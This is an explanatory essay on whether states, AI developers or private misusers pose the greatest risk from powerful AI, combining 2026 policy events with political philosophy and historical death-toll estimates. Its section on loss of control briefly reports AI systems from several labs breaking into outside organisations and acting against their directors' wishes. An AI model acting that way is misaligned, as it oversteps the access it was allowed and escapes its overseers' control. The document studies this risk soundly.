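# Which Actor Poses the Greatest Risk from Powerful AI: the State, a Single Developer, or Private Misuse

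## What does it mean to call one actor the greatest risk?

Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in most fields and can act on its own, in many copies at once. A government, the company that builds such a system, or private people who get hold of it could use it to cause harm. Writers on AI safety disagree about which of them poses the greatest risk. The disagreement matters in practice because a safeguard against one usually gives power to another. For example, a rule that keeps a dangerous model away from the public leaves it with a company or a government.

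The United States went through an early version of this in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* recounts that in April, Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the leading AI company Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Such flaws are as useful to attackers as to the people who repair software, so Anthropic gave the model only to partners it had picked, under the name Project Glasswing. Its rival OpenAI ran a similar scheme called Daybreak. For a few months, these two companies decided who could use the strongest security tools in the world.

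In June the US government began deciding who could use some of the newest AI models. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration, would get its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI objected to the arrangement as a long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said there was "No law. No process. No oversight."

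An executive order that President Trump signed in June lets developers volunteer their strongest models for up to 30 days of government review, so the system is formally not compulsory licensing. The reviewing agencies also help choose which "trusted partners" get early access. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites CNBC sources who described firmer government control, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the review rules were still secret and that the companies that had read them were large ones.

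People dispute how much safety the public got in exchange. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable 5. Even if the action was justified, it gave a few officials discretion that no statute defined. Proposals aimed at the companies have the same effect. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested mandatory testing of AI models, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that a regulator could then forbid a release.

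### How close AI has come

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

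Nobody has shown that such a system exists, but the systems of late 2026 are close enough to make the question practical. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, which is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI assisting human researchers, who still control the process. Staff who used the strongest internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews and seems hard to reconcile with a pace of results that only doubled.

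Two details of the METR study bear on the danger from a developer. The models behind the speed-up were unreleased, so for some months a company could use systems that nobody outside could buy. METR also discloses, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the details could help other developers go faster, is reasonable, but outsiders still have to take a good deal on trust.

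Private individuals are not far behind, because of open-weight models. A developer makes a model open-weight by publishing its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The developer then can't withdraw the model, see how people use it, or stop them from training away its safeguards. An approved-customer list like the one Washington drew up in June can't restrict who uses such a model once it is public.

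In September the software organisation Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, are up to nine months behind. In late November the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index that combines many benchmarks, while the best Chinese model scored 47. A general index is a poor guide to dangerous skills, and the Chinese models were even weaker in cybersecurity. But even a nine-month gap gives hospitals and power companies little time to prepare for open-weight models that can do what closed models do today.

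The warnings also come from interested parties. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, accepts that many people at the big laboratories sincerely worry about safety. He adds that the laboratories have a second reason to want rules, because cheap open-weight models threaten their business.

### Three actors and the cases between them

The state means a government and the armed forces, police and agencies it commands. A developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, together with the people who direct it. Private misuse is deliberate harm done with AI by individuals or small groups who neither govern a country nor run a developer.

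Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already been used for large-scale state-sponsored espionage, and the people carrying out such attacks may be contractors using a commercial model. The state is the actor if it chooses their targets. When a government merely tolerates a gang that robs foreigners, the case counts as private misuse, although pressure on that government may be the only remedy that works.

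Military work is harder to classify. Anthropic supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, and Amodei defends this as necessary for democracies to resist autocracies. If an agency used a company's model to watch its own country's citizens, the state would have chosen that use, but the developer would have made it possible and might have been able to refuse. Both would share the blame, so a tally that assigns each harm to a single actor would misdescribe the case.

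When an employee acts alone, the crime counts as private misuse, even if the employer provided the means. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher at a US Army laboratory, appears to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. He had his skill and materials through a state programme, but nobody in government directed him. An engineer who copied a developer's model and sold it would also be a private actor. If an engineer tampered with the model on the chief executive's orders, the developer would be the actor.

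The sensible test is who directs the use. It settles who is responsible in most of these cases, but someone designing safeguards also needs to know where the access came from. Ivins acted as a private person, but his access came from a government laboratory, so the safeguards were needed there.

### Four harms, and loss of control

People who argue about the greatest risk often have different harms in mind. One is mass destruction, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that shuts down a country's power and water. Another is the seizure of power by people with no right to it. A third is lasting oppression, which differs from seizing power because a government that took office lawfully can oppress its people, and a junta can fall within a week. Oppression becomes lasting through lock-in, when its victims can no longer reverse it. The fourth is unintended disaster caused by carelessness.

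Which actor poses the greatest risk depends on the harm. Amodei, who ranks governments above AI companies as candidates for seizing power, argues that an actor must become strong enough to overcome everyone else to seize power, so the main concern is actors that are already strong or closest to the technology. Destruction doesn't require such strength if attack is much easier than defence, because a defender must then stop every attempt, and the number of small actors becomes the problem. Amodei thinks attack is much easier in biology, where an agent spreads by itself while vaccines require organisation. He is more hopeful about defence against cyberattacks.

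Loss of control means AI systems acting against the wishes of everyone who is meant to direct them. Milder forms have already happened. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations in 2026 by AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Because people train these systems and choose to run them, this report assigns the risk to those people rather than treating AI as a fourth actor. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or legally obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

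Any of the three actors can lose control of an AI system. A developer may cut testing short to beat a competitor, a defence ministry may put a system into service before anyone understands it, or a hobbyist may strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and leave it running. Any ranking of the actors depends partly on who is blamed for these failures. Someone who always blames the company that trained the model will rate developers as more dangerous than someone who blames whoever was running it at the time.

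A perfectly obedient AI system removes the danger of loss of control, but it also gives a would-be dictator or a terrorist the obedience they need.

### Five meanings of "greatest"

Even two people who agree on the actors and the harms can rank them differently, because "greatest" has at least five reasonable meanings.

The greatest risk can mean the actor most likely to cause harm. This definition needs a threshold for severity, because criminals already use AI for small frauds and private misuse would automatically rank first if every fraud counted. It can also mean the actor expected to cause the most deaths, calculated as the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. That measure leaves out oppression that kills few people but ruins many lives. A third meaning is the actor whose harm would be hardest to reverse, since a society can rebuild after a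 terrible year but may never escape an entrenched regime. A funder will care more about which risk is most neglected, meaning that little effort goes into preventing it relative to its size. A legislator often needs to know which risk policy can reduce the most, and by that standard a huge danger that no law can reduce will rank low.

Suppose, with figures invented purely for illustration, that the next ten years look like this.

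| | State | Developer | Private misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance that the damage is permanent, if it happens | 20% | 60% | 1% |
| Current spending on prevention | $500 million | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Expected deaths per $1 million of that spending | 100 | 200 | 20 |
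| Share of the risk that the best policy would remove | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected deaths that policy would prevent | 5,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

People who agree on every fact in the table could still name different actors as the greatest risk, because the answer depends on the measure. Private misuse ranks first by likelihood and by how much policy can reduce the risk. The state ranks first by expected deaths. The developer is the least likely to cause a catastrophe, but ranks first by how permanent the harm would be and how neglected the risk is.

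The ranking is also sensitive to the estimates. If a developer's catastrophe would kill three million people instead of half a million, its expected deaths rise to 60,000, more than the state's. Permanence can mean either how hard a catastrophe would be to undo once it has happened or how likely a permanent one is overall. Multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it would be permanent gives an overall figure of 1.2% for the developer and 1% for the state. If the state's chance of catastrophe were 7% instead of 5%, its overall figure would be 1.4%, higher than the developer's, although a developer's catastrophe would still be harder to undo.

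The table treats the three risks as independent, but the events of June 2026 suggest they are not. Amodei argues that AI could help a terrorist kill millions, and that an overreaction to that danger could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Suppose a policy halves private misuse by letting a ministry decide who may use the strongest models, but this control raises the chance of a state catastrophe from 5% to 6%. The policy prevents 10,000 expected deaths from private misuse and adds 10,000 from the state. The chance of permanent harm falls by a tenth of a percentage point for private misuse and rises by two tenths for the state. Someone who counts deaths should be indifferent, while someone who fears permanent harm should oppose the policy. If the chance of a state catastrophe rose by only half a point, the policy would prevent 5,000 expected deaths on balance and leave the overall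 chance of permanent harm unchanged. Nobody has measured how much the ministry's control would increase the danger from the state.

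## Is government or its absence the greater danger?

A ruler with enough power to stop people from attacking one another also has enough power to attack them. Political philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether people should accept such a ruler. One danger is anarchy, which Hobbes and Locke call the state of nature, where no common authority can enforce rules. The other is tyranny, rule by a person or group whom no one else can check or remove.

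### Hobbes's argument for a single power

Thomas Hobbes published his main work, *Leviathan*, in 1651, as nearly a decade of civil war in England was ending. He argues that although some people are plainly stronger than others, they are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to be safe.

Hobbes argues that equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want something they can't share become enemies. Somebody who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to band together and take it, and the new owners then face the same danger. He thinks the reasonable response is to strike first. Even people content with what they have must do this, because a few others enjoy conquest for its own sake, and anyone who only defends will eventually face an enemy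 who has grown too strong. Hobbes adds glory to competition and mistrust (which he calls "diffidence") as a cause of conflict, because it makes men fight over a smile or a different opinion.

Hobbes's argument that life without government is violent depends mostly on mistrust. He doesn't need to assume that most people are violent, because a few aggressors are enough if nobody can tell who they are. By war he means the whole time in which people know that others are ready to fight, just as bad weather includes the time between showers. People then have little reason to farm, build or trade, because no one can count on keeping the results, and Hobbes calls life in these conditions "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

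In chapter 17 of Leviathan, Hobbes argues that people can't escape the war of all against all just by agreeing to behave, because covenants without the sword "are but words". A small band isn't safe, since a few extra men on the other side can overwhelm it. Members of a large crowd without a leader disagree about how to use their strength and get in each other's way. If they unite behind a commander for one war, they split up once the enemy has gone. Hobbes concludes that everyone must permanently hand their power to one man or one assembly.

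The ruler promises nothing in return, because the subjects make their covenant with one another. Chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, argues that if the ruler had made a bargain with his subjects and some of them claimed that he had broken it, no judge could settle the matter and they would be back to fighting. Hobbes also rejects dividing power, because a ruler who gives away the army can't enforce his courts' judgments, and one who gives away taxation can't pay the army. He blames the English civil war on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared these powers.

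Hobbes then considers the objection that the subjects of such a ruler are at the mercy of his passions. He replies that every government has drawbacks, but even the worst are "scarce sensible" compared with the miseries of civil war or life without law. Rulers also gain little by harming their subjects, he argues, because their own strength depends on their subjects' strength. He thinks rulers press their subjects hard mostly because the subjects won't pay willingly for their own defence.

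This reply is weaker than the argument before it. Hobbes gives good reasons to think some authority is better than none, but they don't show that every authority is. He wrote before governments had killed their own people by the million, and Somalia's years without a central government after 1991 were less uniformly terrible than his account predicts. His point about the ruler's interest holds only when the ruler needs the people he harms. A king who relies on peasants for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep most of them alive. He may still profit from destroying a minority whose land he wants, and a king with a silver mine and foreign mercenaries needs few of his subjects.

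Two of Hobbes's concessions also limit the argument. First, kings have no common power above them and watch each other like gladiators, yet he says this causes less misery than anarchy among individuals, because kings protect their subjects' industry. The lack of a common power therefore leads to disaster only if the parties are as easy to kill as individual people are. Second, he accepts in chapter 14 that nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who comes to kill, wound or imprison him, so even a condemned man may fight his guards. But Hobbes allows no court to side with the man against the ruler, which leaves him only his own strength to enforce the right.

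### Locke's answer

The declared opponent of John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) was Robert Filmer, who defended the divine right of kings, but much of the book works equally well against Hobbes. In section 93, Locke imagines people leaving the state of nature by agreeing that everyone except one man will obey the law. He says they would be taking care to avoid harm from "pole-cats, or foxes" while thinking it safe to be "devoured by lions".

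Locke grants that absolute rulers keep order among their subjects, but says they do it out of self-interest, the way an owner stops his working animals from hurting each other because he profits from their labour. Hobbes treats that self-interest as a reason to trust the ruler, but Locke points out that it doesn't protect the animals from their owner.

He also tests whether people have left the state of nature by asking whether they have a common judge to appeal to. An absolute ruler and his subjects have none, so absolute monarchy ends the state of nature among the subjects but not between each subject and the ruler. In Locke's view, the subject is even worse off than before, because he has lost the right to judge and defend his own cause.

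In section 137, Locke argues that a man exposed to the arbitrary power of one commander of 100,000 men is in a much worse position than a man exposed to that of 100,000 single men. Nobody can be sure that the commander's will is better than anyone else's, and his force is 100,000 times stronger. Locke also doubts that high office improves people, and thinks someone who would have been "insolent and injurious in the woods of America" would probably be no better on a throne.

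The comparison is closer than Locke makes it sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in 1,000 would kill one neighbour a year if nobody stopped him. Among 100,000 men acting separately, that makes 100 killers and 100 deaths a year. A ruler who stops all private killing, and who was picked at random from the same population, has a one in 1,000 chance of being a killer himself. If such a killer would use his army to kill 10,000 people a year, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. Locke's conclusion holds only if the chance of a murderous ruler is above one in 100. That is plausible, since ruthless people seek power and, as Locke says, flattery corrupts those who hold it. But if each private killer also frightens ten neighbours into killing first, as Hobbes expects, 1,100 people a year die under anarchy. The ruler is then less dangerous unless the chance that he is murderous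 is above 11%.

The answer depends largely on how bad life without government is, and Locke's view of it is darker than his reputation suggests. He believes that reason can discover a law of nature that forbids people to harm one another, but he also says that most people are "no strict observers of equity and justice" and that the natural condition is full of fears and dangers. It lacks a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out a sentence. People judge their own cases, and they punish their enemies too harshly and their friends too leniently. Locke thinks a limited government can fix all of this, whereas Hobbes thinks it would collapse back into war.

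Hobbes and Locke both drew on reports about the peoples of the Americas, though neither had been there. Hobbes wrote that many of them had no government and lived in a brutish manner. Locke wrote that their chiefs commanded in war but had little power in peace. He explained that people who lived simply, with few possessions, had little to quarrel about. Even if Locke was right, his account offers limited reassurance about a rich society, where there is far more to steal.

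Locke's scheme has its own weak point, because someone must decide when a ruler has broken the people's trust, and Locke admits that there may be no judge on earth to do it. The people can then only "appeal to heaven", which means fighting, as Hobbes feared. Locke answers that people put up with a great deal and will not revolt until the majority feel the harm and are tired of it. That is a fair answer about the risk of constant rebellion, but it leaves a persecuted minority with a right to resist and no effective way to use it. It also assumes that the people can win. David Hume later gave a reason to think so when he argued that even a tyrant depends on the opinion of the men who carry out his orders.

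### Making the ruler safe

James Madison tried to guard against both anarchy and oppressive government by setting officials against one another. *Federalist 51*, which he published in 1788 to win support for the proposed US Constitution, argues that people need government because they are not angels, and that government needs controls because the people who run it are not angels either. So "you must first enable the government to control the governed" and then oblige it to control itself.

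Madison relies on ambition instead of virtue. According to *Federalist 51*, the people who run each branch need the constitutional means to resist the other branches and personal motives to use them. A president who wants to keep his powers will veto a law that takes them away, and legislators who want influence will refuse him money. Madison adds that the states and the central government will watch each other, and that a large country has so many interests that a majority will seldom unite to oppress the rest. If a strong faction could easily oppress a weak one, he writes, society would be as truly in anarchy as it is in the state of nature. This extends Locke's point about absolute kings to elected majorities.

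American history supports Madison only in part. The Constitution has lasted for more than two centuries with the divided powers that Hobbes thought fatal. But the civil war that began in 1861 supports Hobbes, because the two sides fought over slavery and also disputed whether the states or the Union had the final say. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that political parties had weakened Madison's mechanism. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, its members in Congress have little motive to resist the president. The checks also did nothing for people who held no office and had no vote. The census of 1790 counted nearly 700,000 slaves, whom the law left under their owners' control.

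In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan treats the problem as one of bargaining. Without law, each person divides his effort between producing, stealing and guarding. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution, which reflects how good each person is at all three. Everyone could gain if they all stopped stealing and guarding, but each would gain more by cheating.

In an invented example, two farmers can each grow ten sacks of grain if they spend no effort on raiding or guarding. If both raid and guard, each ends with seven. If only one raids, he ends with twelve and the other with four. Each does better by raiding, whatever the other does, so they stay at seven unless someone enforces the peace. An enforcer leaves them better off if he takes less than three sacks from each. Hobbes in effect believed that anarchy would leave each farmer with about one sack, in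 which case even an enforcer who took eight from each would leave them better off. But once the farmers have disarmed, nothing in the example prevents the enforcer from taking nine.

Buchanan therefore separated two jobs that governments combine. The "protective state" enforces the rights people have agreed on but, like a referee, should not change them. The "productive state" supplies shared goods such as roads, and citizens decide collectively how much to buy. He feared that the protective state would begin to change the rights it was meant to enforce, and that majorities would keep voting to spend other people's money. His remedy was a constitution that limited both states on terms everyone had reason to accept.

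This account clearly explains why people might want a limited state, but not how a written limit binds an enforcer who has all the weapons. Buchanan also admits that when one side is much stronger, the weak may accept a bargain something like slavery in return for more than bare subsistence. Consent under those conditions shows that both sides expect to gain, which is a low standard for a just government.

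Judith Shklar, a political theorist whose family fled Latvia in 1939, argued in *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) that cruelty is the worst thing people do to one another, and that the first job of politics is to prevent the strong from terrorising the weak. She worried most about the state because its agents have unmatched means of force and persuasion. The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job* quotes her aim as ending the "systematic fear" that comes from expecting "institutionalized cruelty". She wanted punishment to be proportionate and necessary, and valued private property because it helps to "divide social power".

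Shklar accepted that any system of law involves some fear, and that only a government can restrain private cruelty. Some readers have found her outlook complacent or conservative because it asks little of politics beyond avoiding the worst. In *Complacent and Conservative?*, Hall sets out to correct several such misreadings. A harder problem is that her principle of putting cruelty first gives little guidance when two fears conflict. A police force with wide powers may frighten one group of citizens while protecting another from a gang, and the principle does not settle which group's fear a legislator should give more weight.

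### Where a company fits

In her essay, Shklar counts the power to hire, pay, fire and set prices among the instruments of coercion, alongside military force. This complicates a dispute that Hobbes and Locke had framed around rulers and subjects. Hobbes did complain, in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, that a great number of corporations were like lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, and he compared them to worms in a man's entrails. But he worried that they weakened the sovereign, and said less about how they treated the people under them.

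The philosopher Philip Pettit compares private and state power in *Republicanism* (1997). He defines domination as being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit calls private domination *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. A government that frees workers from a brutal employer reduces *dominium*, but it increases *imperium* if citizens can't control it.

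Pettit denies that all state coercion is domination. Taxes and laws interfere with people, but they don't dominate them if citizens have an equal share in controlling the government and can contest its decisions. The definition explains why Locke's subject is unfree even under a gentle king. But the philosopher Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that any group of citizens strong enough to restrain a powerful man is also strong enough to dominate someone. If the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, nobody can ever be free of it. Pettit's defenders can reply that laws and habits make some abuses much harder to organise than others, but then freedom becomes a matter of degree and probability.

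In *Private Government* (2017), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies the idea of government to firms. She says that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. It is private when the people under it have no say in how it treats them and no right to hold it accountable. This definition covers absolute monarchies, even though they are states. It also covers the ordinary American workplace, where an employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including what the person says or does after hours. Anderson's examples include poultry workers whose supervisors refused them toilet breaks.

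Anderson rejects the usual answer that a worker can leave, because Italians could emigrate from Mussolini's Italy and he was still a dictator. The economist Tyler Cowen, who responds to her in the same book, thinks she overstates the danger. He argues that firms compete for staff, that many do so by offering pleasant conditions, and that some rules that restrict one worker protect another from harassment. Competition gives real protection to a programmer with three job offers, but very little to a person with a sick child and no savings in a town with one large employer.

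Under Locke's test of a common judge, a company is a subject like any other wherever the law reaches it. An employee whose employer withholds wages can sue, and the court can send officers to collect the money. But the law leaves much to the employer's discretion, and there the company acts as a ruler, though one that usually can't imprison or kill. A company that could ignore the courts would be a lion in Locke's sense, whatever its legal form. A government that regulates companies therefore needs enough power to enforce court orders against them, which again raises the question of who controls the government.

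### Doing without authority

Philosophical anarchists deny that any government has a special right to command. Michael Huemer's *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) opens with a village that suffers from vandals. One villager captures some of them at gunpoint and locks them in his basement. He then demands that his neighbours pay him for the service and threatens to lock up anyone who refuses. Most people would call him a kidnapper and an extortionist. Yet governments also imprison offenders and make everyone pay, so Huemer asks what entitles them to do it.

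Huemer thinks none of the standard arguments for a duty to obey the state works. Few people ever agreed to obey, and staying in the country is poor evidence of consent when the only way to refuse is to abandon home, work and family. A majority vote doesn't create the duty either, because a majority of diners can't vote to make one guest pay for everybody's meal. Huemer takes the argument from good consequences more seriously. If a lifeboat is sinking and the passengers won't bail, one of them may force the others to do it. But the emergency justifies only the force needed to keep the boat afloat, and it gives the person using that force no general right to obedience. Modern governments claim far more than a right to prevent disaster.

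Many people could accept this and still want a small state, but Huemer argues that private firms could do the state's work. People would hire protection agencies, which would take disputes between their customers to a private arbitrator. He expects agencies to avoid fighting because war is expensive and customers would leave an agency that kept starting wars. He also argues from Hobbes's first premise, that people are roughly equal in strength, to the opposite conclusion. Attacking an equal is dangerous, so most people have a reason to leave others alone. In his view, setting up a government removes this deterrent by making some people much more powerful than others.

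Followers of Immanuel Kant reject the comparison with the villager. Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) develops Kant's view that rights remain uncertain until a public authority defines and enforces them. People can honestly disagree about where a boundary lies or how much a thief owes. A private enforcer imposes his own opinion on equals, while a court decides in everyone's name under rules that also apply to the judge. On this view the villager does wrong, even if he catches the right vandals, because he acts as a private person. The reply is strong for governments that follow public rules, but it is no more reassuring than Locke about those that don't. Huemer can also still ask who gave the court the right to speak for everyone.

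Other critics doubt that the agencies would stay separate. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that customers would move to the strongest agency in their area because it would win its disputes, until one firm was in effect a state. In a 1992 article Cowen added that agencies that could cooperate on arbitration could also cooperate against newcomers. Huemer answers that two agencies can agree on an arbitrator without joining a cartel, and that attacking a peaceful competitor would cost more than it earned. His answer is likely to hold only while the agencies are of similar strength and their customers can switch easily. If one firm could easily defeat the others, its customers would face an armed company with no court above it, and they would have no vote.

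## How many people have states, companies and private killers killed?

Locke's comparison of one commander with 100,000 separate men depends on how often rulers turn murderous and how much people kill when no ruler stops them. Researchers have tried to estimate both. Because populations differ greatly in size, the figures below are deaths per 100,000 people per year rather than raw totals.

### Killing by governments

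The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word democide for a government's murder of unarmed people, at home or abroad. The term covers shooting, deliberate starvation, working prisoners to death and the indiscriminate bombing of cities, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle. For *Death By Government* (1994), Rummel collected more than 8,100 published estimates. He set low and high plausible limits on the toll for each of 219 regimes or groups, chose a figure in between that he considered cautious, and added up the chosen figures.

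Rummel estimated that governments murdered almost 170 million people from 1900 to 1987, or about 1.9 million a year. World population averaged roughly 2.7 billion over that period, so the annual rate was about 72 per 100,000 people. He thought the true total could conceivably be near 360 million, a rate of 152. He put deaths in battle at about 38.5 million, a rate of 16.

Choosing a middle figure among published guesses works only if the guesses are sound. The historian Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for communist Yugoslavia in 2004 and concluded that Rummel had inflated them by relying on poor sources. Rummel's figure for the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps, is almost 40 million deaths and affects the world total more. In her 2003 history of the camps, Anne Applebaum cites Soviet archives that record about 2.75 million deaths in the camps and exile villages under Stalin, though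 she warns that the archives are incomplete. Replacing his figure with hers lowers the world total to about 133 million and the rate to 56.

Rummel later raised his total to 262 million for 1900 to 1999, or about 85 per 100,000 people a year. On his web page *20th Century Democide*, he added 50 million deaths in colonies and 38 million from China's famine of 1958–62. He had at first left out the famine deaths because he judged the famine unintended, but he later decided that Mao was responsible for it.

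The colonial deaths also weaken his main conclusion that governments kill more the less anyone can check them. He originally blamed democracies for only about 1% of democide. If democracies had ruled all the colonies where the extra 50 million died, their share would be about a fifth. The real share must be lower, because undemocratic states had colonies too, but 1% looks much too small.

Death tolls also varied widely between governments. Nazi Germany and the communist regimes of five countries account for nearly 128 million deaths, three quarters of Rummel's original total. The Khmer Rouge killed over 31% of Cambodians in less than four years, or roughly 8,000 per 100,000 people a year.

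### Killing without a state

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that people without a state killed one another far more often than people living under one. He averaged the records for 27 stateless societies, mostly hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, and got 524 war deaths per 100,000 people a year. His figure for the whole world in the twentieth century, including genocides and man-made famines, was about 60.

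Several anthropologists have criticized Pinker's evidence. In 2013 Brian Ferguson examined his separate list of prehistoric burial sites and found that it counted some sites twice and included others with only one violent death. He argued that the list was a collection of unusually violent cases. Douglas Fry pointed out that the "war deaths" among the Aché of Paraguay were killings by Paraguayan frontiersmen, which makes them poor evidence about life without a state. Fry and Patrik Söderberg also studied 148 lethal incidents in 21 societies of mobile hunter-gatherers. In more than half, the killer acted alone. Most incidents grew out of personal quarrels or similar motives, and nearly half occurred among one Australian people, the Tiwi.

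Small populations also complicate the comparison. At Pinker's average rate, a village of 200 people would have about one war death a year, so a single raid during an anthropologist's stay can multiply the measured rate several times. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found in 2017 that the share of people who die in war falls as a population grows, among stateless peoples and states alike. Part of the gap Pinker found between the two may therefore come from population size rather than government.

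These objections weaken the claim that ancient people were always at war more than the claim that they were in danger of being killed. People also died in quarrels with neighbours, and Pinker's figure of 524 leaves those killings out. Still, the true average could be far below 524, and nobody has produced an agreed replacement.

### Murder and terrorism

Private killing continues under governments. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which records attacks by non-state groups and individuals, lists about 410,000 deaths from 1970 to 2017, including attackers. Its records for 1993 are missing, so the average is about 8,700 deaths a year over 47 years. Some of the killers were not private in any useful sense, because groups such as Islamic State governed territory while they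 carried out attacks.

| | Deaths a year | Average population | Deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless societies, war only (Pinker) | – | – | 524 |
| Murder by governments, 1900–99 (Rummel's revised total) | 2,620,000 | 3.1 billion | 85 |
| Murder by governments, 1900–87 (Rummel's original total) | 1,930,000 | 2.7 billion | 72 |
| The same, with Applebaum's Gulag figure | 1,510,000 | 2.7 billion | 56 |
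| Deaths in battle, 1900–87 (Rummel) | 440,000 | 2.7 billion | 16 |
| Homicide, 2021 | 458,000 | 7.9 billion | 5.8 |
| Terrorism, 1970–2017 | 8,700 | 5.6 billion | 0.16 |

In a typical recent year, private killers kill more people than governments do. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that in 2017 there were 464,000 homicide victims, 89,000 deaths in armed conflicts and 26,000 deaths from terrorism. Governments killed more people over the past century because a few of them killed millions within a few years.

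### A company that ruled

Nobody has compiled a count like Rummel's for companies. The best-known company with the powers of a government was the English East India Company, which defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and won the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765. The ruler's officials still ran the civil administration, so responsibility for governing Bengal was divided between them and the company when the rains failed in 1768 and 1769.

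As many as ten million people, a third of the population, died in the famine that followed, according to the Environment & Society Portal. That estimate comes from company officials, who had no census and many of whom seldom left Calcutta. The historian Rajat Datta puts the toll at about 1.2 million. The demographer Tim Dyson thinks ten million is very unlikely, partly because many of the missing villagers had left to look for food.

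History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* notes that people in India and Bangladesh blame the famine on the company's greed. There is good evidence for this. The company raised the land revenue by about 30% within a few years of taking over. During the shortage it bought up rice for its army, while its employees and their Indian agents cornered local grain markets. In 1770 its council raised the land tax by a further 10% to meet its revenue targets. Relief kitchens in Calcutta and Burdwan fed about 3,000 people a day in a province of some 30 million.

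But the company did not cause the drought, and a smallpox epidemic struck at the same time. UCHRI's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70*, an account of a doctoral project, also lists changes in the region's rivers and forests as causes. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy thinks the company may have had little room to cut taxes. The company probably made a natural disaster much deadlier. Anyone who counts Mao's famine as killing by a government should judge the company by the same standard, based on what its officials knew and could have done.

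Bengal also fits poorly with Hobbes's view that rulers gain little by harming their subjects. The company depended on Bengal's land tax, so it had a strong reason to keep the peasants alive. It put that year's revenue first anyway, and the famine left about a third of the farmland out of use.

The company held power in Bengal for 93 years, until the British Crown took over in 1858. If the population had stayed at 30 million, a famine toll of one to ten million would average 36 to 358 deaths per 100,000 people a year over that period. If the company's policies caused half the deaths, the range is 18 to 179. Rummel's rate for governments falls inside both ranges. These figures leave out the company's wars and later famines.

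Companies without armies kill mainly through accidents and products. The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal in 1984 killed nearly 3,800 people by the state government's count. Tobacco kills more than seven million people a year according to the World Health Organization, a higher annual rate than Rummel's estimate for governments. Most of them chose to smoke, though, and few people would call selling cigarettes murder.

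### Somalia after 1991

Somalia is a rare case in which one country can be compared with and without a government. Mohamed Siad Barre, who took power in a coup in 1969, made gossip a capital offence and gave his allies other people's land. By the late 1980s, 90% of the state's recurrent spending went to the army and administration. His regime fell in January 1991, and no central government replaced it for years.

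In *Better off stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared the last five years under Barre with 2000–05 on every measure he could find data for.
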